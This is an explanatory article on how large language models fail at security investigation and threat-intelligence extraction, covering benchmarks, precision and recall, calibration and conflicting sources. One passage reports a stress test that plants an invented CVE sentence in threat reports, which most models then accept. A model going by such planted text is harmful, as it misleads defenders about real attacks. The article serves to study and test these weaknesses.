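# How large language models fail in security investigation and threat intelligence

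## What defenders investigate and where language models enter

Security investigation means finding out whether someone has broken into an organisation's computers, how they got in, what they reached and whether they are still there. The people who do it belong to the blue team, the staff who defend an organisation against attack. In larger organisations they work in a security operations centre (SOC), the unit that watches for, investigates and responds to attacks. A related field, cyber threat intelligence (CTI), produces assessed information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they use. Both jobs consist largely of reading log records, tickets, chat messages and other people's reports. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, read and write text quickly and cheaply, and security teams now use them for much of this work.

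### An intrusion from password to theft

In an invented example, Ana works in accounts payable at a 600-person furniture maker. On Monday she gets an email that seems to come from the IT department, follows the link and types her password into a copy of the company's login page. At 02:14 on Wednesday, someone uses that password to log in to the company's VPN, the gateway through which staff reach the internal network from outside. The VPN normally also requires a code from a phone, but IT had turned off that requirement for the accounts department while replacing its phones and forgot to turn it back on.

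Inside, the intruder finds an old file-transfer server with a flaw that has a CVE, the public identifier of a known software vulnerability. The software's maker published a fix ten months ago, but nobody installed it. The flaw gives the intruder control of the server, where a settings file holds the password for the account that runs the nightly backups. That account can read every file in the company. On Thursday night the intruder copies 40 gigabytes of designs and customer contracts to the server, packs them into an archive and uploads it to a commercial cloud storage service.

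All of this leaves telemetry, the logs and other records that computers, networks and cloud services produce. The company sends most of its telemetry to a SIEM, a system that collects these records, lets analysts search them, and raises an alert when something matches a rule. The 02:14 login matches a rule that looks for users on networks they have never used before, so it becomes one of about 200 alerts that week. An analyst then performs alert triage, the first decision on whether to close an alert or pass it on for investigation. The analyst opens Ana's calendar, sees a trade fair in Poznań, and closes the alert, although Ana had cancelled the trip.

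Ten days later, a customer calls to say that its contracts are for sale online. The team now has to do root cause analysis, which means working back from observed damage or failure to the event or weakness that started it. It collects indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a file hash or network address that suggest an intrusion. It also labels the intruder's steps with names from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, where the login counts as "Valid Accounts" and the upload as "Exfiltration to Cloud Storage". The team can then use the labels and indicators to search threat intelligence reports for groups that work this way, and other companies can search their own logs for the same traces. These searches are urgent because the address behind the 02:14 login belongs to a hosting firm, which may rent it to someone harmless next month.

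### Why the work depends on context

No single record tells this story.

| Step | Where the trace is | What the trace leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ana follows the link | Email log | Whether she typed her password |
| Login at 02:14 | VPN log, in universal time | Who was at the keyboard |
| Takeover of the file-transfer server | The server's own disk, which keeps seven days of logs | Nearly everything, by the time anyone looks |
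| Backup account reads the files | File server log, in local time | Why it is reading them |
| Upload | Firewall log | What the archive contained |

To connect the upload with Ana's password, an analyst has to notice that the upload came from the file-transfer server, find which internal address had connected to that server, and look up which user the VPN had assigned that address to at the time. Two of the clocks differ by an hour, and the logs that are kept for seven days are no longer available.

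Much of the rest is local knowledge. The backup account reads thousands of files at three every morning, so the volume is normal. Thursday's reads were unusual because they came from the file-transfer server instead of the backup server, but an outsider could not know which machine runs the backups. The upload also looks harmless, because the marketing department sends its catalogues to the printer through the same storage service.

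The calendar also affects the investigation. If the investigators accept the triage analyst's belief that Ana was in Poznań, they will start their account at the file-transfer server and give the missing fix as the root cause. The company will then install the fix, change the backup password and close the case. Nearly every sentence in the write-up will be true, but Ana's password will still work, the VPN still won't require a second code, and the intruder will be able to return the same evening.

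### What a language model does with the evidence

A large language model takes in text and computes how probable each token (a word or piece of a word) is as the next one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The model is first trained on enormous quantities of text, and further training makes its answers more useful and teaches it to work through a problem in steps. The answers can be very good, but the same procedure can produce a true or a false sentence about the 02:14 login, in the same tone. The confidence that the text expresses may also not match how often the model is right (the match between the two is called calibration).

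Facts about this particular furniture maker reach the model mostly through its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The largest commercial windows hold about a million tokens, and a gigabyte of raw logs runs to a few hundred million, so a person or a program has to choose what goes in. Increasingly, the choice falls to an LLM agent, a language model that calls tools such as the SIEM, reads the results and chooses its next step. If the agent never looks up which machine runs the backups, that fact never enters the window.

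Suppose, though, that every relevant record does fit. Finding a planted passage in a very long text is nearly a solved problem. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports scores on a test in which a long conversation contains eight identical requests and the model must return the reply to one of them. Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of up to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%.

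Following a trail from record to record is harder, as experiments with scientific citations show. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) gave eight models texts of up to 200,000 tokens containing papers and their reference lists, and asked, among other things, whether a chain of citations connected one paper to another. The texts contained every necessary fact, along with unrelated material and dead-end trails as long as the true one. Across all question types, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% correctly when the chain had eight papers and 54% when it had 32. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed between 83% and 87% up to 16 papers, then dropped to 59%.

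On yes-or-no questions with chains of 16 papers or more, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" to almost everything, which made them no more accurate than guessing. Tran and Saparov then took multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker sibling of Sol, had answered with 68% accuracy, and added the option "none of these", which was never correct. Luna picked it 85% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 14%. It also wrote about half as much text, as if it had stopped searching sooner. Gemini 3.8 Flash was unaffected, at 97% accuracy. This bias matters in a SOC because a finding of "no connection" closes the alert.

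The models also had to count all the papers connected to a starting paper, which resembles counting the machines an intruder reached. Four of the eight models never got a count right. An agent that can run code might do better, because a few lines of code solve all of these puzzles exactly. But that works only once somebody has turned the records into clean links. In the furniture maker's case, most of the work is deciding whether two records belong together when they have different clocks and different names for the same machine.

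Longer input alone can make a model less accurate, though newer and stronger models are less affected. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) padded short exam questions with irrelevant text up to 30,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model even then, could still recite the question word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. When Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, removed irrelevant text and kept the facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 gained 8 and 10 percentage points on one test, while Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 barely changed. Tran and Saparov likewise found no significant loss in the two models they tested from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, but with at most 100 questions per setting, they could have missed a moderate one.

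Some recent models still have this problem. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lose accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens and make least use of evidence in the middle of the input. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that performance fell by an average of 23.9 points across 11 models as inputs grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. It fell fastest when the answer had to combine facts from several documents. Blindly shortening the input, for example by trimming a log export to make it fit, can also make results worse. In Arjmandi's experiment, removing three quarters of the text from the middle, relevant or not, lowered GPT-5.5's score from 92% to 31%.

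The event that matters in a security log also tends to look almost exactly like thousands of irrelevant ones. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, among others, on finding word sequences that met a rule. The leading models did well on several of the plain versions but worse when the text also contained near misses, such as a sorted run of words with one pair swapped. *LOCA-bench* (2026) found that as agents' context fills up, they tend to stop early, mistake partial evidence for a complete review, and sometimes garble values they had retrieved correctly a few steps before.

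The best evidence on the models of late 2026 comes from outside security. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs several long-document benchmarks. On the easiest, *AA-LCR v1.1*, which uses document sets of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the top models score between 86% and 89%. Scores are far lower on *MLCR-AA*, which uses long, fragmented medical records and is probably the closest of these benchmarks to an incident file. Claude Fable 5.2 leads there with a pass rate of 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 41.7%. On GDP.pdf, a set of professional questions about 100 documents totalling 4,592 pages, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra met every criterion on 33.2% of tasks. This standard is severe because one overlooked footnote fails the whole task, but an investigation that overlooks one cancelled trip fails in much the same way.

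### Counting the errors

Four measures recur in tests of models on this work. Suppose ten of the furniture maker's 200 alerts came from real attacks. A model reads all 200 and flags twelve as attacks. Eight of the twelve are real and four are false alarms, so the model missed two of the ten real ones.

Precision is the share of reported items that are right: 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of true items that the model reported: 8 of 10, or 80%. Each of the two dismissed attacks is a false negative, a real attack or fact that the system missed or dismissed. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

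F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

Accuracy would overstate how well the model did. It judged 194 of the 200 alerts correctly, which is 97%, but a model that dismissed every alert unread would score 95% and catch no attackers. F1 avoids this problem, but it treats precision and recall as equally important. For the furniture maker, a false alarm takes perhaps twenty minutes of an analyst's time. If Ana's login is one of the two false negatives, the company loses 40 gigabytes of contracts and designs.

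### What security teams report

Few organisations publish such counts for their own operations, so the broadest picture of daily use comes from surveys. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, surveyed 536 IT and security practitioners for its July report, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026). Of these, 78% said their organisation actively uses AI in its security strategy, up from 50% in 2025. That figure covers all kinds of AI, including tools with no language model. The answers about generative AI are more relevant here, with 56% using it to analyse logs, 51% to explain threats, 40% to write incident reports and 23% to hunt for threats. Incident investigation is now the most common use of AI overall, at 47%, up from third place a year earlier. Most deployments are still limited, and only 27% of those using AI call theirs mature.

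Complaints have grown along with use. In the SANS survey, 63% of respondents reported significant shortcomings in detecting or responding to threats, up from 45% in 2025, chiefly false alarms, trouble recognising new threats, and confident output that was wrong. When SANS asked how often an AI security tool had led the team in the wrong direction in the past twelve months, 32% said never, 23% said one to five times, 20% six to ten, 13% eleven to twenty, and 9% more than twenty. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor quoted in the report, doubts that the tools have got worse and thinks teams now use them at a scale where their flaws are more visible. That is plausible, though a survey cannot separate the effect of wider use from that of worse tools.

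These are self-reports, and they could mislead in either direction. SANS did not ask how often teams use their tools, and being misled twenty times in a year may be a good record for a team that consults its tools a hundred times a day. But people can report only the errors they noticed. Only 25% of respondents track recall, so a team could easily answer "never" while its tool dismissed real attacks. The sample also leans towards adopters. Bromiley states that all 536 respondents' organisations use AI or plan to, which seems inconsistent with the 4% reported elsewhere as having no such plans. The SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors with an obvious interest in the subject, including Google, Microsoft and Fortinet.

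Practitioners trust AI more with some tasks than with others. Asked where they have confidence in AI decisions without human involvement, 49% named threat classification, 37% alert triage, and only 30% confirming that a threat is real. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human*, Bromiley attributes this to the tools being "good at structured problems and weak at novel, context-dependent calls". He advises checking in proportion to the harm a mistake could do. However, checking takes time, and people under pressure are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough independent checking. Reading every log by hand is also too slow for some intrusions. In the same interview, Bromiley described one he had worked on that began with a malicious software package and went from first reconnaissance to spreading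 between machines within minutes.

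## Extracting facts from 350 full-length threat reports

After a security company investigates a hacking group, it usually publishes its findings as an article of a few thousand words. A SIEM can do little with an article, so before the furniture maker's team can search its logs or decide what to patch, somebody has to read the text and pull out which group was responsible, when the attacks began, which CVEs the group exploited and how it got in.

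Language models looked very good at extracting facts from threat reports in early tests, which mostly used single sentences or paragraphs. Qian's *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026) reports that published claims of 83% to 97% precision were based on inputs of 18 to 106 words. Whole reports are harder because, as *CTI2TTP* (2026) points out, they spread the attackers' techniques over dozens of paragraphs, and nobody has marked in advance which passages are relevant.

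Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, all leading models of 2024, on 350 whole reports. The reports averaged 3,009 words, and the longest had 21,569. Even that one came to only about 28,000 tokens, while the smallest of the three context windows held 128,000, so nobody had to cut anything. (Qian later counted only 315 distinct reports in the same collection, so some of the 350 are probably one document entered for several campaigns.)

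The prompt told the model to work as a threat intelligence analyst, took it through the task in steps and listed the permitted answers. The model had to return four kinds of fact:

- the group behind the attacks
- the campaign, meaning the group together with the date its attacks started
- the CVEs exploited
- the attack vectors, meaning the techniques that got the attackers in, under their MITRE ATT&CK names

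### How a passing mention becomes a wrong answer

The answer key came from *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022), which collected the reports to study how quickly companies need to install updates. One of its examples shows why the task is harder than it sounds. A report on the group APT12 mentions a June 2014 blog post about attacks from March 2011 to May 2014. It then describes an email that the group sent to a Taiwanese ministry on 24 August 2014, with a Word file that exploited CVE-2012-0158. The correct start date for this campaign is August 2014, but the passage also contains three other dates and a CVE number that includes a year.

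The same problem occurs with other groups. Di Tizio and colleagues looked at an older, automatically built dataset and found CVEs wrongly attached to a group called admin@338. The source was a report on Poison Ivy, malware that several groups used, which described several of their campaigns. The software had linked group names to CVE numbers because they appeared in the same document. Di Tizio and colleagues warned that any automatic procedure would collect CVEs that a human reader would discard immediately, such as those from past campaigns or related examples.

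Language models understand far more of the text than that software did, but they still make this mistake. Qian tested newer models on the same collection in October 2026 and sorted a sample of 360 answers from two cheap ones, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. When the results were scaled up to all the answers counted as wrong, about 66% were background mentions, meaning names or numbers that were in the report but belonged to another event. Another 20% concerned the right event but were missing from the answer key. Only 1.2% had no support in the text. Other language models did the sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a separate count also found few unsupported answers. Of the wrong CVEs that GPT-6.1 Sol, a flagship OpenAI model, returned, 99.7% appeared somewhere in the report.

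Searching the report for a suspicious CVE is the obvious check, but it would miss nearly all of these errors because the wrong CVEs also appear there.

### Scores by type of fact

The table gives the range of scores across the three models that Mezzi and colleagues tested. The first three score columns are for the models as their makers supplied them, and the last is for the same models after fine-tuning (further training on solved examples).

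| Fact | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.68–0.80 |
| Campaign | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.58–0.61 |
| CVEs | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.76–0.80 | 0.70–0.71 |
| Attack vectors | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.67–0.87 |

Each report has one group and one campaign, so a wrong answer counts as both a false positive and a false negative, and precision equals recall. The models usually named the right group. Their scores fell another 12 to 15 points when they also had to get the start date right.

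The models missed about one in ten CVEs, and about three in ten of those they reported were wrong. If the furniture maker patched from such a list, it would spend some of its time on flaws the group never used.

Precision was weakest for attack vectors, where nearly half of GPT-4o's answers were wrong. The model has to turn a description into a category, and descriptions don't always fit neatly into one. For example, Qian quotes the phrase "malicious hyperlink in the email attachment" from one report, but ATT&CK has separate entries for emails with a harmful link and emails with a harmful attachment.

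The models did much better when they had the report. In a second test, Mezzi and colleagues gave them only a group's name and description and asked for other facts. Recall for CVEs was 0.06 to 0.17, while the models scored 0.70 to 0.78 on the group's country. Gemini and Mistral scored 0.02 on the type of group, but Gemini rose to 0.54 when given a few solved examples. Its first score was probably low because it didn't use the expected set of labels.

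### Examples and further training

Adding solved examples to the prompt, a method called few-shot prompting, raised the F1 score for extracting CVEs by 0.03 to 0.06 in all three models but lowered the score for groups by 0.03 to 0.07.

Fine-tuning usually made the results worse. Mezzi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 70% of the reports, about 245, and tested them on the rest. F1 fell in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and type of fact. Recall for CVEs dropped from around 0.9 to between 0.63 and 0.69, while precision rose or hardly changed, so the fine-tuned models listed fewer CVEs overall. Defenders would rarely accept such a loss of recall in exchange for higher precision.

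The big exception was Gemini on attack vectors, where F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.87, with precision rising from 0.68 to 0.89 and recall from 0.74 to 0.84. Part of the gain may come from learning the most common answer, which the test can't distinguish from better reading. In Di Tizio and colleagues' data, 122 of the 162 campaigns that exploited a known flaw used spear phishing (emails written for a particular target). A model that has learned this will often be right without reading the report closely, but it will do worse on groups that usually attack in other ways.

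In the fine-tuning results, the scores for GPT-4o and Mistral are identical to two decimals for every type of fact, in both precision and recall. A copying error seems more likely than two different models producing the same scores. The strongest evidence that fine-tuning hurts therefore comes from Gemini, whose scores fell for everything except attack vectors.

### Measuring confidence

Errors at this rate would matter less if the model could indicate which answers to doubt. A team could then accept every answer above 90% confidence and check the rest by hand, but only if the model is well calibrated.

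The usual measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) defines as follows. Sort n answers into M groups, or bins, by confidence. In each bin, take the gap between the average confidence, conf, and the share of answers that are right, acc. Then average the gaps, giving each bin B a weight according to how many answers it holds:

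ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|, summed over bins m = 1 to M

Suppose a model extracts ten CVEs. It gives six of them 95% confidence, and three of the six are right. It gives the other four 70%, and three of those are right.

ECE = 6/10 × |0.50 − 0.95| + 4/10 × |0.75 − 0.70| = 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.29

On average, then, the model's confidence is 29 percentage points away from its accuracy. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration, but Pavlovic (2025) explains in *Understanding Model Calibration* that a low value doesn't make a model good. If 70% of a set of pictures show cats, a model that answers "cat, 70%" every time has an ECE of zero. The ECE also depends on the number of bins.

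Mezzi and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) for CVEs, from 0.28 to 0.18, but worsened it for campaigns (0.25 to 0.48), groups (0.16 to 0.25) and attack vectors (0.13 to 0.27).

The Brier score, a second measure, helps explain the 0.48. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For campaigns after fine-tuning, it was also 0.48. The two measures match when a model is almost certain of everything, and both then equal its error rate. So fine-tuning probably left GPT-4o's confidence close to 100% and made it wrong more often. The 0.13 for attack vectors looks too low. Nearly half of those answers were wrong, and the Brier score was 0.46, about what a model with that error rate would get if it were certain of every answer.

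Whether this result shows overconfidence depends on how confidence is measured. Mezzi and colleagues multiplied together the probabilities that GPT-4o had assigned to each token of an answer, which measures how predictable the wording was. Once a model has started to copy "CVE-2012-" from a report, the remaining digits are almost certain to follow, even if the CVE belongs to a different campaign. Longer answers also tend to get lower values, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one. An answer that lists four attack vectors will therefore tend to get a lower value than an answer that lists one, whether or not they are right.

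Token probabilities are also often unavailable. Of the three models in the test, only GPT-4o provided them, and the services that Qian used removed them. Qian tried two substitutes. The first asked the model for a confidence between 0 and 100, and it typically gave 80 or more when only 5% to 32% of its answers were right. The second ran the same extraction five times and counted how often each answer came back, which was much better calibrated. For CVEs, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.21 in the two cheap models, compared with 0.84 to 0.94 for the stated confidence.

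A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. Qian inserted one sentence into each of 45 reports, tying an invented CVE to the attack. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted the invented CVE in 95.6% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in all of them. Their stated confidence was about as high as for the real CVE. The test is slightly unfair, since a person who had only that report would probably believe the sentence too. The remedy is to compare sources, which introduces other errors. The results were more damaging in a second version, where the inserted sentence said outright that the CVE had nothing to do with the case. DeepSeek still attached it to the attack 26.7% of the time, and GLM 4.5%. Qian did not run these experiments on GPT-6.1 Sol.

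### Ten runs of the same prompt

Mezzi and colleagues also call the models inconsistent. They ran each prompt ten times, with a fixed random seed and the temperature set to zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the software should always choose the most probable one. They computed a confidence interval for each result from the ten scores. For extraction, all but one of the intervals were at most about 0.02 wide, and the other was 0.03.

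Such small variation hardly supports the word "inconsistent". But the intervals may be too narrow, because some of the paper's main scores lie outside them. GPT-4o with examples in the prompt, for instance, scored 0.72 on campaigns, while the interval for the same setting runs from 0.69 to 0.70. Either the two calculations used different reports, or the scores varied more between sessions than within one.

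A larger problem with judging consistency by a total score is that changes in individual answers can cancel out. A model could get 70 of 100 reports right on Monday, then get ten of those wrong and ten others right on Tuesday. It would score 70 both times, but its answers would have changed for 20 reports, and an analyst who asked about one of those would record a different fact depending on the day.

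Tests outside threat reports suggest that this is common. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) also ran models ten times at temperature zero and measured the share of questions that got the same answer every time. For GPT-4o with solved examples, it was 99.6% on simple navigation puzzles and 50% on college mathematics. When they ran a small Llama model on their own machines without the usual speed-ups, its output was identical each time. They suspect that output from commercial services varies because the services process many customers' requests together.

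More recent models show the same pattern. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) ran ten models five times each on a set of physics software tasks. The average score typically varied by about 0.013, but 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task switched between pass and fail at least once. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) tested security scanners running on Qwen3.6. F1 varied by less than 0.02 in 23 of 28 settings, but two of the scanners changed many of their verdicts on individual items.

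Setting the temperature to zero may not be possible. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) had language models grade the coursework of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, gave 65.2% of the students the same total every time. GPT-5, which did not allow a temperature below 1, did so for 13.0%.

The claim of inconsistency may well be right, but the published scores don't establish it. Mezzi and colleagues could have settled the question by computing, from the runs they had, the share of reports for which all ten runs gave the same answer.

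Some changes in a model's answer between runs are also harmless. The security company SentinelOne found this in tests of five OpenAI and Anthropic models released in 2025, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph* gives the example of an IP address that appears in a table with no explanation, in a report mostly about the servers from which attackers send commands. One analyst will label the address a command server, while a stricter one will write "None", meaning that the report doesn't say. SentinelOne's experts accepted more than one label in such cases, and the models switched between the accepted labels from run to run.

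### How well would a person do?

Mezzi and colleagues conclude that language models are not ready for real threat intelligence work, but they did not test analysts on the same reports under the same conditions. Without that comparison, a recall of 0.9 is hard to judge, because analysts also overlook things when they read several reports in a row.

The closest thing to a human baseline is the agreement between the researchers who made the answer key. Two researchers read each report independently, and a third resolved their differences. Di Tizio and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 when two people always agree. Kappa was 1 for CVEs, 0.976 for dates and 0.863 for attack vectors. Attack vectors accounted for 27 of the 42 disagreements in 652 entries, so people also find these the hardest to classify.

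These figures suggest that careful readers do much better than the models did, especially on CVEs. But they show only that the two researchers agreed, not that they were right, and the researchers were building a dataset with no alerts waiting. Also, when two reports named different CVEs for the same campaign, Di Tizio and colleagues recorded both in the answer key. A model that read only one of the reports could therefore lose recall for a CVE that wasn't in that report.

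SentinelOne directly compared the speed of its analysts with that of language models. The analysts needed 41 minutes per report to extract and label indicators of compromise, while the models averaged about 3.3 minutes. Even the slowest model was roughly six times as fast as a person. SentinelOne calls the results preliminary, and it sells security software and develops this kind of automation itself. If an analyst spent 15 minutes reviewing the model's output for each report, the job would still take less than half as long as before.

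### Newer tests on long reports

Qian's experiment is the closest to a repeat of the original with current models. On the 93 reports held back for testing, the two cheap models found between 81% and 98% of the facts in the answer key, depending on the type of fact. GPT-6.1 Sol found 90% of the CVEs. Precision was very low. Only about 6% of the CVEs that GPT-6.1 Sol returned were in the key, and GLM-5.3-Flash listed 15 CVEs per report, though the key never had more than two.

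Mezzi and colleagues used a different matching rule when they measured GPT-4o's precision at 0.67, so the tenfold gap doesn't show that models have got worse. Qian's key contains only the main CVEs of each campaign, and any other CVE that a model extracted counted as an error, even if it did belong to the attack. Qian's figures can still be used to compare models under one rule, and the flagship had no clear advantage, with an average F1 for groups of 0.684 against 0.675 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. No comparable test covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

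Small decisions about scoring can change the result considerably. Many hacking groups have several names, and Qian's program at first marked "Winnti Group" as wrong where the answer key had "APT41", another name for the same group. Once the program recognised such aliases, DeepSeek's precision on groups rose from 0.39 to 0.57 without any change in its answers. Hakim and Song (2026), in *Ranked by the Matcher*, scored the same set of extracted statements under different matching rules and got F1 values from 0.16 to 0.70. They also examined the publications behind twelve extraction systems and benchmarks and could reconstruct the matching rule for only five. When a buyer compares two vendors' F1 scores, the difference may be due more to how they were scored than to the products.

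Language models can still clearly outperform older tools within a single test. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) compared a system built on a language model with LADDER, an older tool without one, on 105 labelled reports. The new system found 46.4% of the ATT&CK techniques and LADDER found 15.8%, both with a precision of about 19%. However, the new system listed nearly 24 techniques per report, and about four fifths of them were wrong.

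Better instructions help with some facts. When Qian told the models to return only the main groups in a report, F1 for groups rose by 0.11 for DeepSeek and 0.17 for GLM. The same approach barely improved F1 for CVEs. SentinelOne let its models answer "None" when the evidence was weak, so they didn't have to guess. But a cautious model may then withhold facts that the report supports, so a team has to decide whether wrong facts or missing facts are worse.

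That decision depends on what the team will do with the answer. Among other tasks, SentinelOne's models had to determine whether a web domain belonged to the attackers or to an innocent company whose site they had hacked. A team can safely block the attackers' own domain, but if the domain belongs to the furniture maker's timber supplier, blocking it also stops orders to the supplier.

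## Combining conflicting sources into a threat assessment

Once the furniture maker's team has extracted the facts from several reports, it has to combine them into a threat assessment, which is a judgement about who is probably behind the intrusion, what they may do next and how to respond. The assessment can be wrong even if the team extracted every fact correctly, because reports contradict each other, copy each other and go out of date.

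### Two reports about one address

Suppose the intrusion happened in November, and the team finds two reports on the address behind the 02:14 login. In February, a security company traced the address to a group it calls Marten, which spies on shipbuilders and used the address to send commands to its malware. In October, another company saw the same address in attacks by Heron, a group that logs in with stolen passwords, copies files and threatens to sell them.

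A model asked to name the attacker might choose Marten because the February report is longer and more detailed. It might also take the shared address as a link between the groups and write that Marten and Heron work together, or are one group under two names. The second mistake would be worse because the merged group would have the habits of both, so the team would spend days looking for spying malware that was never there.

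The two reports could both be right, because the address belongs to a hosting firm that could have rented it to Marten in the winter and to Heron in the autumn. An analyst would check when each company saw the address in use and give the February report very little weight for a login in November. The analyst would then look at what the intruder did. A stolen password, files copied to cloud storage and contracts offered for sale fit Heron much better than Marten, but many other criminals work the same way. So Heron is the leading candidate, the only evidence for Marten is an old address, and the intruder may be someone neither company has written about. The team could also search its VPN log for other addresses that Heron used in October.

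Meng and colleagues (2026) describe a real case of this mistake in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*. Two groups had exploited CVE-2022-1388, a flaw in F5's BIG-IP network devices, with the same public script. For a while they also shared addresses at a "bulletproof" hosting provider, which ignores complaints about its customers. One group had also copied some of the other's habits. An automated system attributed both campaigns to one attacker, even though the groups used different malware and attacked different industries. The paper names neither group, so outsiders can't check the case.

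### Testing 15 models on 28 tasks

Meng and colleagues tested 15 models to find out why language models make such mistakes. Eight were general-purpose models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and seven were adapted to security work, such as Foundation-Sec-8B. All date from 2025 or earlier.

The 28 tasks covered four stages: putting raw observations in context, identifying the attacker, predicting what would happen next and choosing countermeasures. The test items came from existing benchmarks, supplemented with public vulnerability databases, shared lists of indicators and software makers' security bulletins. The item counts for the tasks add up to about 54,000, but some items belong to more than one task. The prompt instructed the models to use only the documents supplied and allowed them to reply that they needed more context.

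The best model chose the right attacker from a list of candidates 89% of the time. Models did less well at deciding whether attackers had reused an indicator across incidents, a task close to the furniture maker's problem. The best security model reached an F1 of about 0.75 on that task, and the best general model reached about 0.68. But security models usually did worse than general ones. When asked whether a vulnerability affected a particular system, most security models scored 0.55 to 0.56, while the best general models scored 0.82 to 0.88.

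Many of the tasks call for free text, such as a timeline or a response plan, so Meng and colleagues first had to decide what counted as a failure. They measured how closely each answer resembled a reference text, such as an official advisory, and sorted the answers into bands by score. People read a few answers in each band and set the cutoff scores for a pass and a fail. A program applied those cutoffs to the rest and sent borderline cases to a person. People read less than 1.5% of the answers in total.

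People read a sample of the failures and drew up a list of failure types. A language model sorted the remaining failures into these types or "other", and people reviewed the "other" group and added types until they found no new ones, which brought the list to 15. Four models then labelled every failure, saw one another's labels and labelled it again. A person decided whenever the four disagreed or a label changed between rounds, which happened in under 1.8% of cases.

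This procedure saves a lot of reading, but nobody checks a label that all four models agree on, even if it is wrong. Three of the four were also among the models being tested. Meng and colleagues compared their results with human labels and found nearly the same overall shares, for example 22.33% against 22.29% for conflicting reports, but similar shares don't show that the individual labels match. The resemblance scores are also a weak measure for free text, because a correct answer in different words can score badly.

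### Why the answers were wrong

The 15 types fall into three classes. The percentages below appear to be shares of the failed answers. They add up to 148% across all types because one failure can have several causes.

In a spurious correlation, the model treats two things as connected because they appear together. The most common type accounted for 15.7% of failures and includes the F5 case, where the system took a shared script and shared addresses as evidence of a shared attacker. The background mentions that dominated Qian's extraction tests are another type. For instance, GPT-5 was given a Microsoft bulletin listing many CVEs and a threat report that cited one of them, PrintNightmare, and concluded that the attackers had exploited every CVE in the bulletin. Background mentions made up only 4.1% of failures here, probably because few of the 28 tasks consist of extracting facts from a report.

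The second class, contradictory knowledge, covers cases where sources disagree and the model picks the wrong one or blends them. Conflicting reports about the same attack or fix accounted for 22.3% of failures. After a group called Hafnium broke into Microsoft Exchange mail servers in 2021, some advisories described the patches as a complete fix. Others warned that web shells, small back doors the intruders had left on the servers, still worked after patching. A system using a Qwen model retrieved both kinds of advisory and overrated the patches. The two kinds are easy to reconcile, because a patch keeps new intruders out but doesn't remove the ones already inside.

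In the third class, which Meng and colleagues call constrained generalisation, a model handles new threats badly because it falls back on familiar ones. Unfamiliar kinds of attack accounted for 23.1% of failures. In 2023, criminals exploited a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit and reached the payroll company Zellis, and through it customers such as the BBC. The model treated this as an ordinary ransomware case with one victim and underestimated the damage.

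Errors of one class can also lead to errors of another. In the MOVEit case, early analysis treated exploitation of the flaw as a general attack on Microsoft's web server software, so the later stages started from a wrong description. A model that has to name the attacker usually cannot detect that an earlier step was wrong.

### Changing the details to find the cause

A label such as "spurious correlation" is only a guess about why a model failed. To test these guesses, Meng and colleagues changed details that they thought should not affect the answer, such as the date or the victim's industry, and left the description of the attack alone. If the answer changed, the model had apparently been relying on those details. They call this the counterfactual consistency check, and its score is the share of edited versions that get the original answer:

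Ω = (1/K) × Σ 1[answer to version k = original answer], summed over versions k = 1 to K

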